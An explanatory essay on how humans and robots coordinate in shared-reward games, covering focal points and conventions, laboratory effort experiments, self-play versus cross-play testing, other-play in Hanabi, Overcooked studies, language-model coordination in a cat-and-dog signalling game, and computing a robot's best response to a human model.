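People often solve symmetric problems by using information that the payoff table leaves out. Crawford compares two traffic situations. Drivers who meet head-on must make the same choice, both keeping left or both keeping right. When drivers meet at a crossing, one must go and the other must stop. Apart from the names of the actions, these are the same game, with two good outcomes worth 1 and two bad ones worth 0. Yet a whole population can adopt the rule "keep left" but not the rule "go". If drivers at a crossing can't tell their roles apart, the best they can do is for half of them to go and half to stop, which works half the time.

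A traffic light solves this by giving the drivers different roles. The opposite rule, stop on green and go on red, would work equally well. A human and a robot already have different roles, so they can follow a rule such as "the human moves first and the robot adapts". But even if the robot knows who leads, it still doesn't know which drink red stands for.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them and that each expects to stand out to the other. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested the idea in the early 1990s. They asked some people to name something, such as a flower or a year, and asked others to try to name the same thing as a partner they could not see. The people trying to match did so far more often than the first group's answers would have if paired.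 Both partners gained if they matched and neither gained otherwise, so this was a strict common-payoff game with many tied optima, much like choosing a code for the buttons.

Mathematics does not identify focal points, because what stands out depends on language, culture and how the problem is described. An engineer who has spent a year with a machine may think a code is obvious when no customer would guess it.

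Precedent is a more dependable guide where there is one. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when another regularity would have served as well. Past success gives each person a reason to expect that others will follow it again. This accounts for why a convention persists better than it accounts for how one starts, and it is little help with a device unlike anything people have used before. Precedent can also preserve a poor convention, because anyone who departs from it alone does worse.

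Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of the usual game-theoretic question, "What should I do, given what the other will do?" The player finds the best combination of actions and carries out their own part. This gives them a reason to leave an inferior equilibrium, which individual best responses cannot provide. Team reasoning also fairly describes the coordinator that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to compute joint optimal pairs. It works only if the partner reasons in the same way, and when two plans tie for best, the players still need a focal point or a precedent to choose between them.

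### How people coordinate in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on inferior equilibria come from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford describes them in detail. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. A student's earnings in each round were

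$0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort) + $0.60.

Each student earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any effort level was an equilibrium if the whole group chose it, but every student earned the most when that level was 7. After each round, the students learned the group's lowest effort. Total earnings in a typical two-hour session could range from $5.74 to $35.30.

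| Group | Cost of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 people | $0.10 per unit | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| 14–16 people | none | 84% chose the highest effort at once, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round |
| 14–16 people, costs restored | $0.10 per unit | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Same two people each round | $0.10 per unit | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
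| New partner each round | $0.10 per unit | No clear trend |

Group size matters because one cautious person is enough to lower the minimum. If a person expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 when the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. A single partner therefore has to be only slightly more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of sixteen, if the others choose independently, each of those fifteen has to be more than 95% likely to choose 7.

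An assistance game with one person and one robot is closer to the fixed pairs than to the large groups, and the pairs' results are encouraging. Most of these people had just ended up at the lowest effort in the large groups, yet nearly all of them returned to the highest effort when they played with a fixed partner.

The students' payoffs were not fully common, however, because each paid for their own effort. In a pair where one chose 7 and the other 1, the first earned $0.10 and the second $0.70. Against a partner equally likely to choose 1 or 7, both choices earned $0.70 on average. If the pair had pooled and evenly split its earnings, choosing 7 would have earned each student $0.85 on average, and choosing 1 only $0.55. The experiments with costly effort therefore make low effort look safer than it would be in an assistance game.

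Only the treatment with free effort fits the definition of a common-payoff game, because without the cost term everyone in the group received the same amount. The game still had many inferior equilibria, but nearly everybody chose the best one. This carried no risk, because a student who chose 7 could never earn less than by choosing a lower level. The human in the button game likewise risks nothing by signalling. The students faced only one best outcome, though, so this treatment doesn't show how people choose between tied codes.

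In experiments published in 1991, the same economists made each person's earnings depend on the group's median effort and on how far their own effort was from it. Almost all of the nine-member groups converged completely, within five or ten rounds, on the first round's median, which had arisen by accident but served as a precedent. A group that started around 4 would settle there and earn $1.00 each, although they would have earned $1.30 each if everyone had chosen 7.

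One version removed the advantage of a higher median, so that all seven levels were equally good. Crawford reports that the players then seemed to coordinate by using the numbers the experimenters had attached to the levels. Here, too, payoffs were not strictly common, because a player's straying from the median reduced that player's own payoff.

### What a designer can use

Claus and Boutilier list three ways for players to settle on an equilibrium: they can communicate, follow a convention that somebody imposes, or learn an equilibrium by playing together. Each is only partly available to a robot's designer. The designer can impose a convention on the robot but not on the person. The robot can announce its code, and the person has no reason to doubt it because the two share a reward, but the announcement has to reach the person and be in a language they already know. The robot can also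 learn the person's code during use, but it will serve some wrong drinks while it learns.

Payoff dominance is useful for screening robot policies. It lets the designer reject a robot that ignores the buttons, even though that robot is part of an equilibrium, without predicting anything about users. Making the robot respond to red and blue does not lower the expected payoff, even if the person presses the same button every time. This no longer holds when a wrong guess does more damage. If a wrong drink earned −1 instead of 0, responding to the buttons would earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the robot should prefer a tray worth 0.7 unless p was above 0.85.

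Team reasoning is the least reliable principle, even though it describes what a joint solver does. The designer can program the robot to carry out its half of the best plan, but the person has to find the same plan without a solver. There is no reason to expect the person to pick the same code out of the 3,628,800 that are possible for ten drinks.

Precedents and focal points do carry over, because the robot can adopt whatever people already do. If other machines in the building use red for tea, the new one should too. Where no precedent exists, printed labels on the buttons create a focal point. The labels don't change the payoffs, but they break a tie that can't be broken using the payoff table alone.

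A robot built on a language model may pick up some of these associations from human writing. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen language models scenarios based on classic games. On average, the models chose the action best for the group in 80% of coordination scenarios and 57% of stag hunts. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 across 25 models. The models in these studies played against other models or fixed programs, so the scores don't measure whether a model and a customer would give red the same meaning.

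The designer can find that out by watching people use the unlabelled buttons, and so can choose an equilibrium by estimating p. If p is 0.8, the robot should leave the tray in the kitchen. If people split evenly, the robot can't earn more than 1/2 however it interprets the buttons. Bringing the tray is then its best option, and the designer should print the labels.

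## Testing a jointly trained policy with an unfamiliar partner

In the button game, a designer can easily see which code the robot has learned, but in a larger game the policy is a neural network, and nobody can identify its conventions by looking at the weights. A simple way to detect them is to train several pairs separately, swap the partners and measure how far the score falls.

### Self-play and cross-play

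A self-play score is what two policies from the same training run earn together. A cross-play score is what policies from different runs earn together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the standard procedure, which works as follows for an assistance game. The designer runs one training program S times and changes only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and its random choices. Run i produces a human policy πᵢᴴ and a robot policy πᵢᴿ. The designer then scores every human policy with every robot policy, which fills an S × S table. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and its average is the self-play score:

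SP = (1/S) Σᵢ J(πᵢᴴ, πᵢᴿ).

The average of all the other entries is the cross-play score:

XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) Σ J(πᵢᴴ, πⱼᴿ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score (SP − XP). In the button game, every successful run scores 1 in self-play. If each run is equally likely to learn either code, the expected cross-play score is 1/2, so the expected gap is also 1/2. With ten drinks and ten buttons, the expected gap is 0.9.

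A designer who does only two training runs may miss the problem, because half the time both will end up with the same code. With eight runs, the chance that all end up with the same code is 1 in 128. A few bad runs can also distort the average. In one of Wolski and colleagues' experiments, three of the eight runs were much weaker than the rest. Those three would appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, so the researchers used each run in only one pairing per comparison.

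A large gap shows that the policies depend on conventions that arose in their own training runs. A small gap is less informative, because a robot that ignores the buttons earns 1/2 with every partner and so has no gap. The cross-play score itself therefore matters too. Runs of the same program may also share a bias. If a quirk of the software leads every run to interpret red as tea, cross-play will be perfect, but the robot will still fail with customers who press blue for tea.

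Wolski and colleagues checked part of this second worry. They wrote 22 versions of one training program for the cooperative game Yokai, varying details such as the network's depth and starting weights, and kept the 11 that played well enough. Partners trained with different seeds of the same version averaged 4.89, and partners from different versions averaged 4.85, so in Yokai changing the seed was about as hard a test as changing the version. However, all the versions used the same learning rule, and no partner was human.

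### Why self-play works better in competitive games

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker, games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If self-play converges to an equilibrium of such a game with two players, each policy guarantees its player a minimum expected score whatever the opponent does, and an opponent's mistakes can only help. Equilibrium policies from separate runs are also interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one the opponent has learned.

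In a common-payoff game, a partner's mistake can leave the program worse off than it would have been had the partner played optimally. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive one, the program picks a branch that earns it 3 if the human plays optimally, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative one, it picks a branch where both players could earn 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game. A joint optimal policy is therefore the best one to follow when the partner follows their part of it, but it may be the worst when they don't.

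Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that a competitive learner keeps meeting new situations because its opponent earns rewards for finding its weaknesses. Two cooperating learners have no such incentive once they reach an equilibrium, so they keep practising the same routine and neither learns how to respond to a partner who departs from it.

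### The Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues tested this with people in 2019. They built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns both of them 20 points. Both know the recipe, so the game has no hidden reward parameter θ. This separates coordinating with a person from learning what the person wants.

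The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two and trained a network on each half to imitate the players. One network served as a human model for training, and the other stood in for a human at test time. They then compared three main kinds of agents (trained programs): those that learned by self-play, those that trained within a small population of other programs, and those that learned a best response to the human model.

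The first two kinds of agent scored very well with their own training partners but much worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match a network that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did better. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the stand-in played imperfectly, but an agent trained with the stand-in itself scored much higher than the first two kinds did.

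Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. Across all kitchens, its lead was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). The researchers excluded 41 games from this analysis in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

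The failures seemed to come from mismatched conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. People learned to work around these habits during a game, but the stand-in could not learn, which probably explains why the differences were smaller with people.

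These results favour a best response to a human model over joint training, provided the model is good enough. When the researchers replaced the trained agent with a planner that assumed the human model was exact, the planner often got stuck in loops with the stand-in. The trained agent may also have done better because the human model behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, which exposed the agent to a wider range of situations, and not because the model imitated people. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent through self-play in many different kitchens and checking whether it learns more general ways to cooperate.

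### Other-play

Another approach is to keep joint training but prevent it from relying on arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because no other lever has the same payoff.

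Other-play finds that lever by changing how training works:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries. These are the ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged.
2. Before each training game, the program draws a random symmetry for each player separately. Each player sees the game, and acts in it, through its own labels.
3. The program scores the pair as usual and adjusts the policies to raise the score.

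Other-play maximises the average of J(πᴴ, φ(πᴿ)) over all symmetries φ, where φ(πᴿ) is the robot's policy after relabelling. A pair can no longer score well by agreeing on what red means, because red for one player may be blue for the other. In the button game, both codes now earn 1/2 on average. If the robot can also bring a tray with both drinks, worth 0.7, other-play trains it to do so.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the players have a limited supply of hints about colour and number. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the five colours give 120 symmetries. The researchers added other-play to an existing training method, with and without an extra task in which the network predicts whether its own cards are playable. They trained twelve agents of each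 type:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods looked equally good in self-play, but agents trained with the existing method could barely cooperate when paired with each other. For example, one agent gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Combining card prediction with other-play worked best. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, perhaps because it encourages agents to act on the literal information in hints.

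Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their seed. That 3-point drop was a poor predictor of its drop of almost 15 points with people.

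Other-play needs a list of symmetries, which Cui, Hu and colleagues note are computationally hard to find in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). They instead trained a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at once. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps other-play but has the agents discover relabellings themselves. These relabellings need only preserve the expected score of good policies, and eleven were enough to train agents that scored well in cross-play.

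Some secret conventions still work after the colours are relabelled. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

For a robot that will serve people, the bigger drawback may be that other-play ignores what labels mean. The robot would still bring the tray if the buttons were labeled "tea" and "coffee", or if people pressed red for tea 80% of the time. Other-play finds the best policy for two designers who agree to use it and share nothing else. A designer who can use a focal point, or has watched customers, has information that the method doesn't use.

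### Varying the partners and the kitchens

Training a robot with many different partners can also prepare it for unfamiliar ones. In fictitious co-play, a common version of this method, the designer first trains several pairs of agents by self-play and saves copies of each agent at early, middle and late stages of training. The designer then trains a new agent to do well with partners drawn at random from these copies, which no longer learn.

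The new agent maximises its average score over the pool, which makes it a best response to a human model in which the person behaves like one of the pool's members. It can also use its partner's early moves to work out which kind of partner it has. Joint training supplies the simulated partners, but the robot's policy comes from solving the best-response problem, in which the human policy is fixed.

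The result then depends on which partners are in the training pool. Agents trained by self-play may all divide the work in the same way, and varying their random seeds and skill levels does little to change that. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents in Overcooked with partners that did only part of the job. When the partner filled the pot but never started it, a self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game but never started the pot either, so it served nothing. An agent trained by fictitious co-play also served nothing with that partner. When the partner only served soup, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot, while an agent trained by *PopGen*'s method put in about five per game.

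Designers have tried several ways to widen the pool of partners. One method, described in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), looks for partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with each other. The paper also trains a generative model of partners on simulated play, then adjusts it with a small amount of human data. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give their simulated partners human limits, including total reaction delays of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds.

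Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019. They began with a grid game in which two players must go to different green squares. Agents trained by self-play on one grid couldn't coordinate with a new partner on who should go to which square. Agents trained by fictitious co-play could adapt to a new partner on that grid, but failed when the squares moved. Self-play on randomly generated grids solved both problems. An agent trained this way scored 0.931 on an unseen grid with an unfamiliar partner, close to the 0.955 a perfect partner would have earned.

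For Overcooked, researchers wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and trained a single agent by self-play for three billion steps. With real people, it outscored agents trained with varied partners, and participants rated it the best to cooperate with. Training in many kitchens favours habits that work widely, because a habit such as always using the top pot is of little use when the pots are in different places in each kitchen. The result weakens the claim that joint training can't prepare a robot for people. It also gives some support to the alternative explanation of the 2019 study's results, that a wider range of situations matters more than human data.

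Training in varied kitchens does not remove every convention. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game with two goals, in which two players are rewarded only when both stand on the same goal. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but their scores fell when the partner was new. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods by training a pool of partners in many kitchens, then training a new agent with that pool, again in many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which required anticipating its partner.

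Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others, in random order, in two of the standard kitchens. It scored significantly higher than each of the other five, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in those kitchens, while four of the others had trained specifically for them. In tests with simulated partners, it also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner it put its onion in the nearest pot, but with a weaker partner it tended to finish filling another pot so that at least one soup would cook.

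This is the strongest recent result from tests with people, but none of the methods used for comparison had trained on human data. It therefore doesn't show whether training with varied partners and kitchens works better than training a best response to a model learned from people, the method that performed best in 2019.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually compare agents by cross-play or with a learned human model first. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the new agent also ranked first on both tests. Neither test can safely replace trials with people. The self-play agent in Hanabi did well in cross-play but badly with people, and *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that learned models of Overcooked players cover only part of what real players do. Simmons and colleagues have designed a study to compare cross-play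 rankings directly with results from people, but have not yet run it.

### Language models and the "natural" code

The agents discussed so far learned each game by playing it many times. A language model can play from a written description and can draw on extensive information about human conventions, so one might expect it to find the code a stranger would use. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine small games. The most revealing is Cat and Dog, a version of the button game in which mistakes are heavily penalized.

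Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a wall. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both without penalty. She can also remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then guesses the animal or declines to guess for a reward of 0.5. Both players gain 10 if he guesses correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong.

There are two useful codes: light on for cat, or light on for dog. If Alice and Bob use the same one they earn 10, and if they use opposite ones they earn −10. When each picks a code at random, the four combinations are equally likely and the average is

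¼ · 10 + ¼ · 10 + ¼ · (−10) + ¼ · (−10) = 0.

If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal and they earn −5 + 10 = 5 for certain. If she uses the light instead and Bob acts on it, they earn 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, where p is the probability that Bob shares her code. Alice should therefore signal only if p is above 3/4.

In one experiment, five language models each wrote programs to play both roles. The instructions explained that the programs would meet partners written separately, and told the models to aim for a high cross-play score. The averages were:

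| Who plays | Score | Score with shared principles |
|---|---|---|
| One program in both roles | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Without the shared principles, programs by different models did slightly worse than random codes would. For some models, testing a model's programs only with each other would have hidden the problem. Gemini 3 Pro's programs, for example, scored a perfect 10 with each other but averaged −1.63 with other models' programs.

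The models looked for an obvious code but found different ones. In a game where the models chose their moves directly, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither code was inherently better, then paired "on" with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called it "the natural convention" that a light means dog, because a light is an active warning. The programs' codes conflicted in similar ways. Many ranked cat before dog and on before off, which matches cat with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matches cat with "off". Even if every model ranked the animals alphabetically, describing the game in German would reverse the order, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

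More reasoning did not reliably improve results. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because it more often wrongly concluded that a shared code existed. Claude Opus 5 did improve, from never removing the wall at low effort to removing it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time even at high effort. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy could worsen results. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials without being told this, but in only about 5% when told. It instead turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal.

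Meaning helped when it pointed to one answer. In a game where players use cards to hint at other cards, the models that chose their moves directly did about as well as people and used the same kinds of inference. They did badly in Cat and Dog because the words suggest several codes, and the models treated the first plausible code as one their partner shared.

To remedy this, Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents a short written statement of principles. Under it, agents should avoid any signal they could replace with an equivalent one, and any division of roles they could just as well reverse. The statement is close to a verbal version of other-play, and it likewise steers agents to the safe option. When four models chose their moves directly with the statement, every pairing earned exactly 5. The programs also did much better with unfamiliar partners, but their self-play score was lower.

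The statement can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can try a code, see whether it works and keep using it. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points with a copy of itself without the statement, but when the statement was included, the two copies took the safe option in every round and earned 50. A good rule would have to account for how many rounds remain, as Boutilier's planning method does.

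In an assistance game the human has the private information, so the human plays Alice and the robot plays Bob. Only the human can remove the wall. The robot has to decide whether to trust the light, and guessing earns more on average than the 0.5 for declining if the robot reads the light correctly more than 52.5% of the time. Suppose people turn the light on for a cat and leave it off for a dog 80% of the time. A robot that knows this earns 6 on average by guessing, more than the 5 guaranteed when the human removes the wall.

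## How to compute the robot's best response to a fixed human policy

Once a robot knows how often people turn the light on for a cat, it can treat the person as a process with known odds instead of a second player with choices to make. The robot is then the only decision-maker in the planning problem. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, sets out the general method, building on the models of Fern and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Shah explained the method in 2022 on the podcast TalkRL.

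### The assistance POMDP

The designer starts with an assistance game and a human model π̂ᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), which gives the odds of each human action for every state and every θ. Four steps turn these into an assistance POMDP, a planning problem for the robot alone:

1. Put θ into the hidden state, which becomes the pair (s, θ), as it was for the coordinator.
2. Fold the human into the transitions and observations. If the robot takes action aᴿ, the human takes aᴴ and the world moves to s′ with probability π̂ᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ). The robot then observes aᴴ and s′.
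3. Average the reward over the human's actions: r(s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ π̂ᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).
4. Start from the prior and update the belief by Bayes' rule after each human action: b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π̂ᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). As in the coordinator's update, T drops out.

What remains is to plan. The value of the best plan from state s with belief b is

V(s, b) = max over aᴿ of Σ b(θ) π̂ᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) [ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V(s′, b′) ],

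where the first sum runs over θ and aᴴ and the second over next states. The belief b′ on the right is the one the robot will hold after it sees aᴴ, so the plan takes account of what the robot expects to learn later. A policy that reaches this value is a best response to π̂ᴴ.

Some human models depend on more than s and θ. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) includes the person's internal state in the hidden state and adds a rule for how the internal state changes. The same approach works for the person who used a second button press to show whether the first drink was right, since the designer only has to add the first drink to the state.

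### One belief update and one decision

Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. Suppose that before she left, the robot saw her take a lemon out of the fridge, and that the human model gives the odds of this for each pie:

| Pie | Prior | Chance of taking a lemon | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
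| Apple | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Blueberry | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Cherry | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.24, and dividing each by 0.24 gives the new belief. Blueberry has overtaken apple.

Suppose the right pie is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the bother. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot's best plan is to make the crust now, ask Alice when she gets home, and then add the filling, which earns 0.9. Baking a blueberry pie at once earns 0.5 on average. Waiting until she gets home to start would get the same answer but make the pie late. Asking is worthwhile only while the robot's best guess has less than a 90% chance of being right.

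Shah contrasts assistance games with reward learning, in which one module infers what the person wants and another then acts on the result. Such a system can't form the pie plan, because the plan combines baking with a question the robot will ask later.

### Which behaviours survive

The reward has no term for asking questions, so a question is useful to the robot only if a likely answer would change what it does next. Shah imagines a household robot whose only goal is to learn the reward function. It might ask what colour its owner would paint the house, or where they would hide if Martians landed. The answers would give it information about θ, but a robot that plans its questions together with its actions would put off the question about Martians until the answer could affect what it does.

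To estimate the value of asking a question, the robot must predict the answer, which requires the human model. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model predicts the answers for a household robot. The robot samples possible sets of preferences from its belief, and for each set, the language model simulates the answer of a user with those preferences. The robot then updates its belief on that answer and calculates how much better it could do.

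Waiting survives too. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a person who gives no information at first and then announces the whole reward function. The announcement comes with probability p at each step, whatever the robot does. They prove that until then the robot should maximise

(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

at each step, with discount factor (1 − p)γ. Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is what the robot could earn from s if it knew the reward function, and both averages run over the possible reward functions. The second term rewards the robot for keeping its options open. A taxi driver without a passenger does something similar by waiting where many likely customers are close. If the designer expects the announcement after about five steps, p is 0.2. The problem is an ordinary MDP, and so easy to solve,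 because the robot learns nothing until it learns everything.

By doing work that all the likely goals share, the robot can also make a person's ordinary behaviour more revealing. Suppose the human in the cooking game acts as if alone, and the robot prepares the meat first. A human making soup then chooses between bread and tomatoes, while one making a sandwich always takes bread. After one human action, the robot's best guess of the goal is right 75% of the time, up from 67%, even though the human's policy hasn't changed.

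The wait that meant "sandwich" in the joint solution can't arise here. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that a belief update depends on the entire human policy, because what an action reveals depends on what the person would have done under every other θ. A joint solver can change that policy to give a pause a meaning. Here the policy is fixed, so if the modelled human pauses equally often for both dishes, a pause carries no information. The modelled human also can't start using pauses as signals just because the robot would understand them. If real people do signal, the designer has to include those signals in π̂ᴴ.

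### Inverse reinforcement learning as a special case

In this construction, the robot's belief update is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when the human is an isolated expert, who does whatever earns the most reward on their own turn as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a two-phase game in which the robot first watches the human and then acts alone.

In their example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. An isolated expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, so a robot that sees two staples rules out every value above 1/2. The average of the remaining values is 1/4. Since the robot will learn nothing more, it can act as if θ were 1/4, so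 it makes 90 staples (worth 67.5) rather than 50 of each item (worth 50).

IRL supplies the belief in this calculation, and different IRL algorithms correspond to different human models, such as a perfect expert or one who makes Boltzmann errors. The same action leads to a different belief under a different model. For example, if people made two staples only when θ was below 1/3, and one of each when θ was between 1/3 and 2/3, seeing two staples would lower the robot's average estimate of θ to 1/6. Seeing one of each would make the average 1/2, and the robot would then do best to make 50 of each.

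Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the isolated expert's policy is not always the human's best response to a robot that learns this way, so the two policies need not be an equilibrium.

In the two-phase form, the robot can help only after it has finished learning. An IRL robot, for example, watches someone bake an entire cake and then helps with the next one. In the assistance POMDP, a robot that sees someone gathering ingredients can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. According to Shah, assistance reduces to reward learning when all the communication happens before the robot acts. Alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting does not restore the benefits of assistance if the two modules still plan separately.

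### Advice to someone who may not take it

The robot's best response can differ from the obvious policy even when the robot knows exactly what the person wants. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) studies an assistant that can only make suggestions. The user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise follows their own habits.

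The example has two choices. Going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the game. Going right leads to a second choice, where left loses 1 and right earns 1. The best play is to go right twice, which earns 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the start and earns 0.5. At the second choice, they would pick at random and earn 0 on average.

Suppose the assistant always suggests the best action for the task, which is right. With probability 1 − α the user refuses at the start, goes left and earns 0.5. With probability α they reach the second choice, where they accept again with probability α and earn 1, or refuse and earn 0 on average. The total is

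(1 − α) · ½ + α · α = (1 − α)/2 + α².

This beats the unassisted 0.5 only if α² > α/2, or α > 1/2. The user does worst at α = 1/4, ending up with 0.4375, because the assistant has led them to a place where they need more help and will probably refuse it.

To find the best response, Dieckow and Murena build the user into the transitions. A suggested action happens with probability α, and the user's habit decides the rest. The assistant should still suggest right at the second choice, but at the start it should do so only if α is above 1/2:

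| α | No help | Always suggest the task's best action | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

They state without proof that, in general, the best response to the actual user never does worse than no help. To see why, consider an assistant that suggests, in every state, the action that would be worth most if the user carried on alone afterwards. A user who accepts does at least as well as they would have done on average without help, and one who refuses does what they would have done anyway. This rule therefore never makes the user worse off, and the best response earns at least as much as this rule.

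The guarantee holds only if the assistant knows α and the user's habits. When it doesn't, Dieckow and Murena treat both as hidden, and the assistant updates a belief over them from the user's actions. In the example, if the assistant suggests going right at the start, the user goes right only by accepting. If α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, seeing the user go right raises the probability that α is 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8. In a simulated grid world, an assistant that learned this way matched one that already knew the user, for values of α up to 0.3. When simulated users became less willing to accept suggestions over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the states where they mattered most. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested the method with people.

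### Why designers usually fix the human policy

The simplest reason to compute a best response to a fixed human policy is that a joint solver returns policies for both the human and the robot, but the designer can install only the robot's. Training users or labeling buttons may bring people closer to the solver's human policy, but any effect will show in their behavior, and the designer can include it in the human model. I think this argument is hard to answer, and most of the others depend on it.

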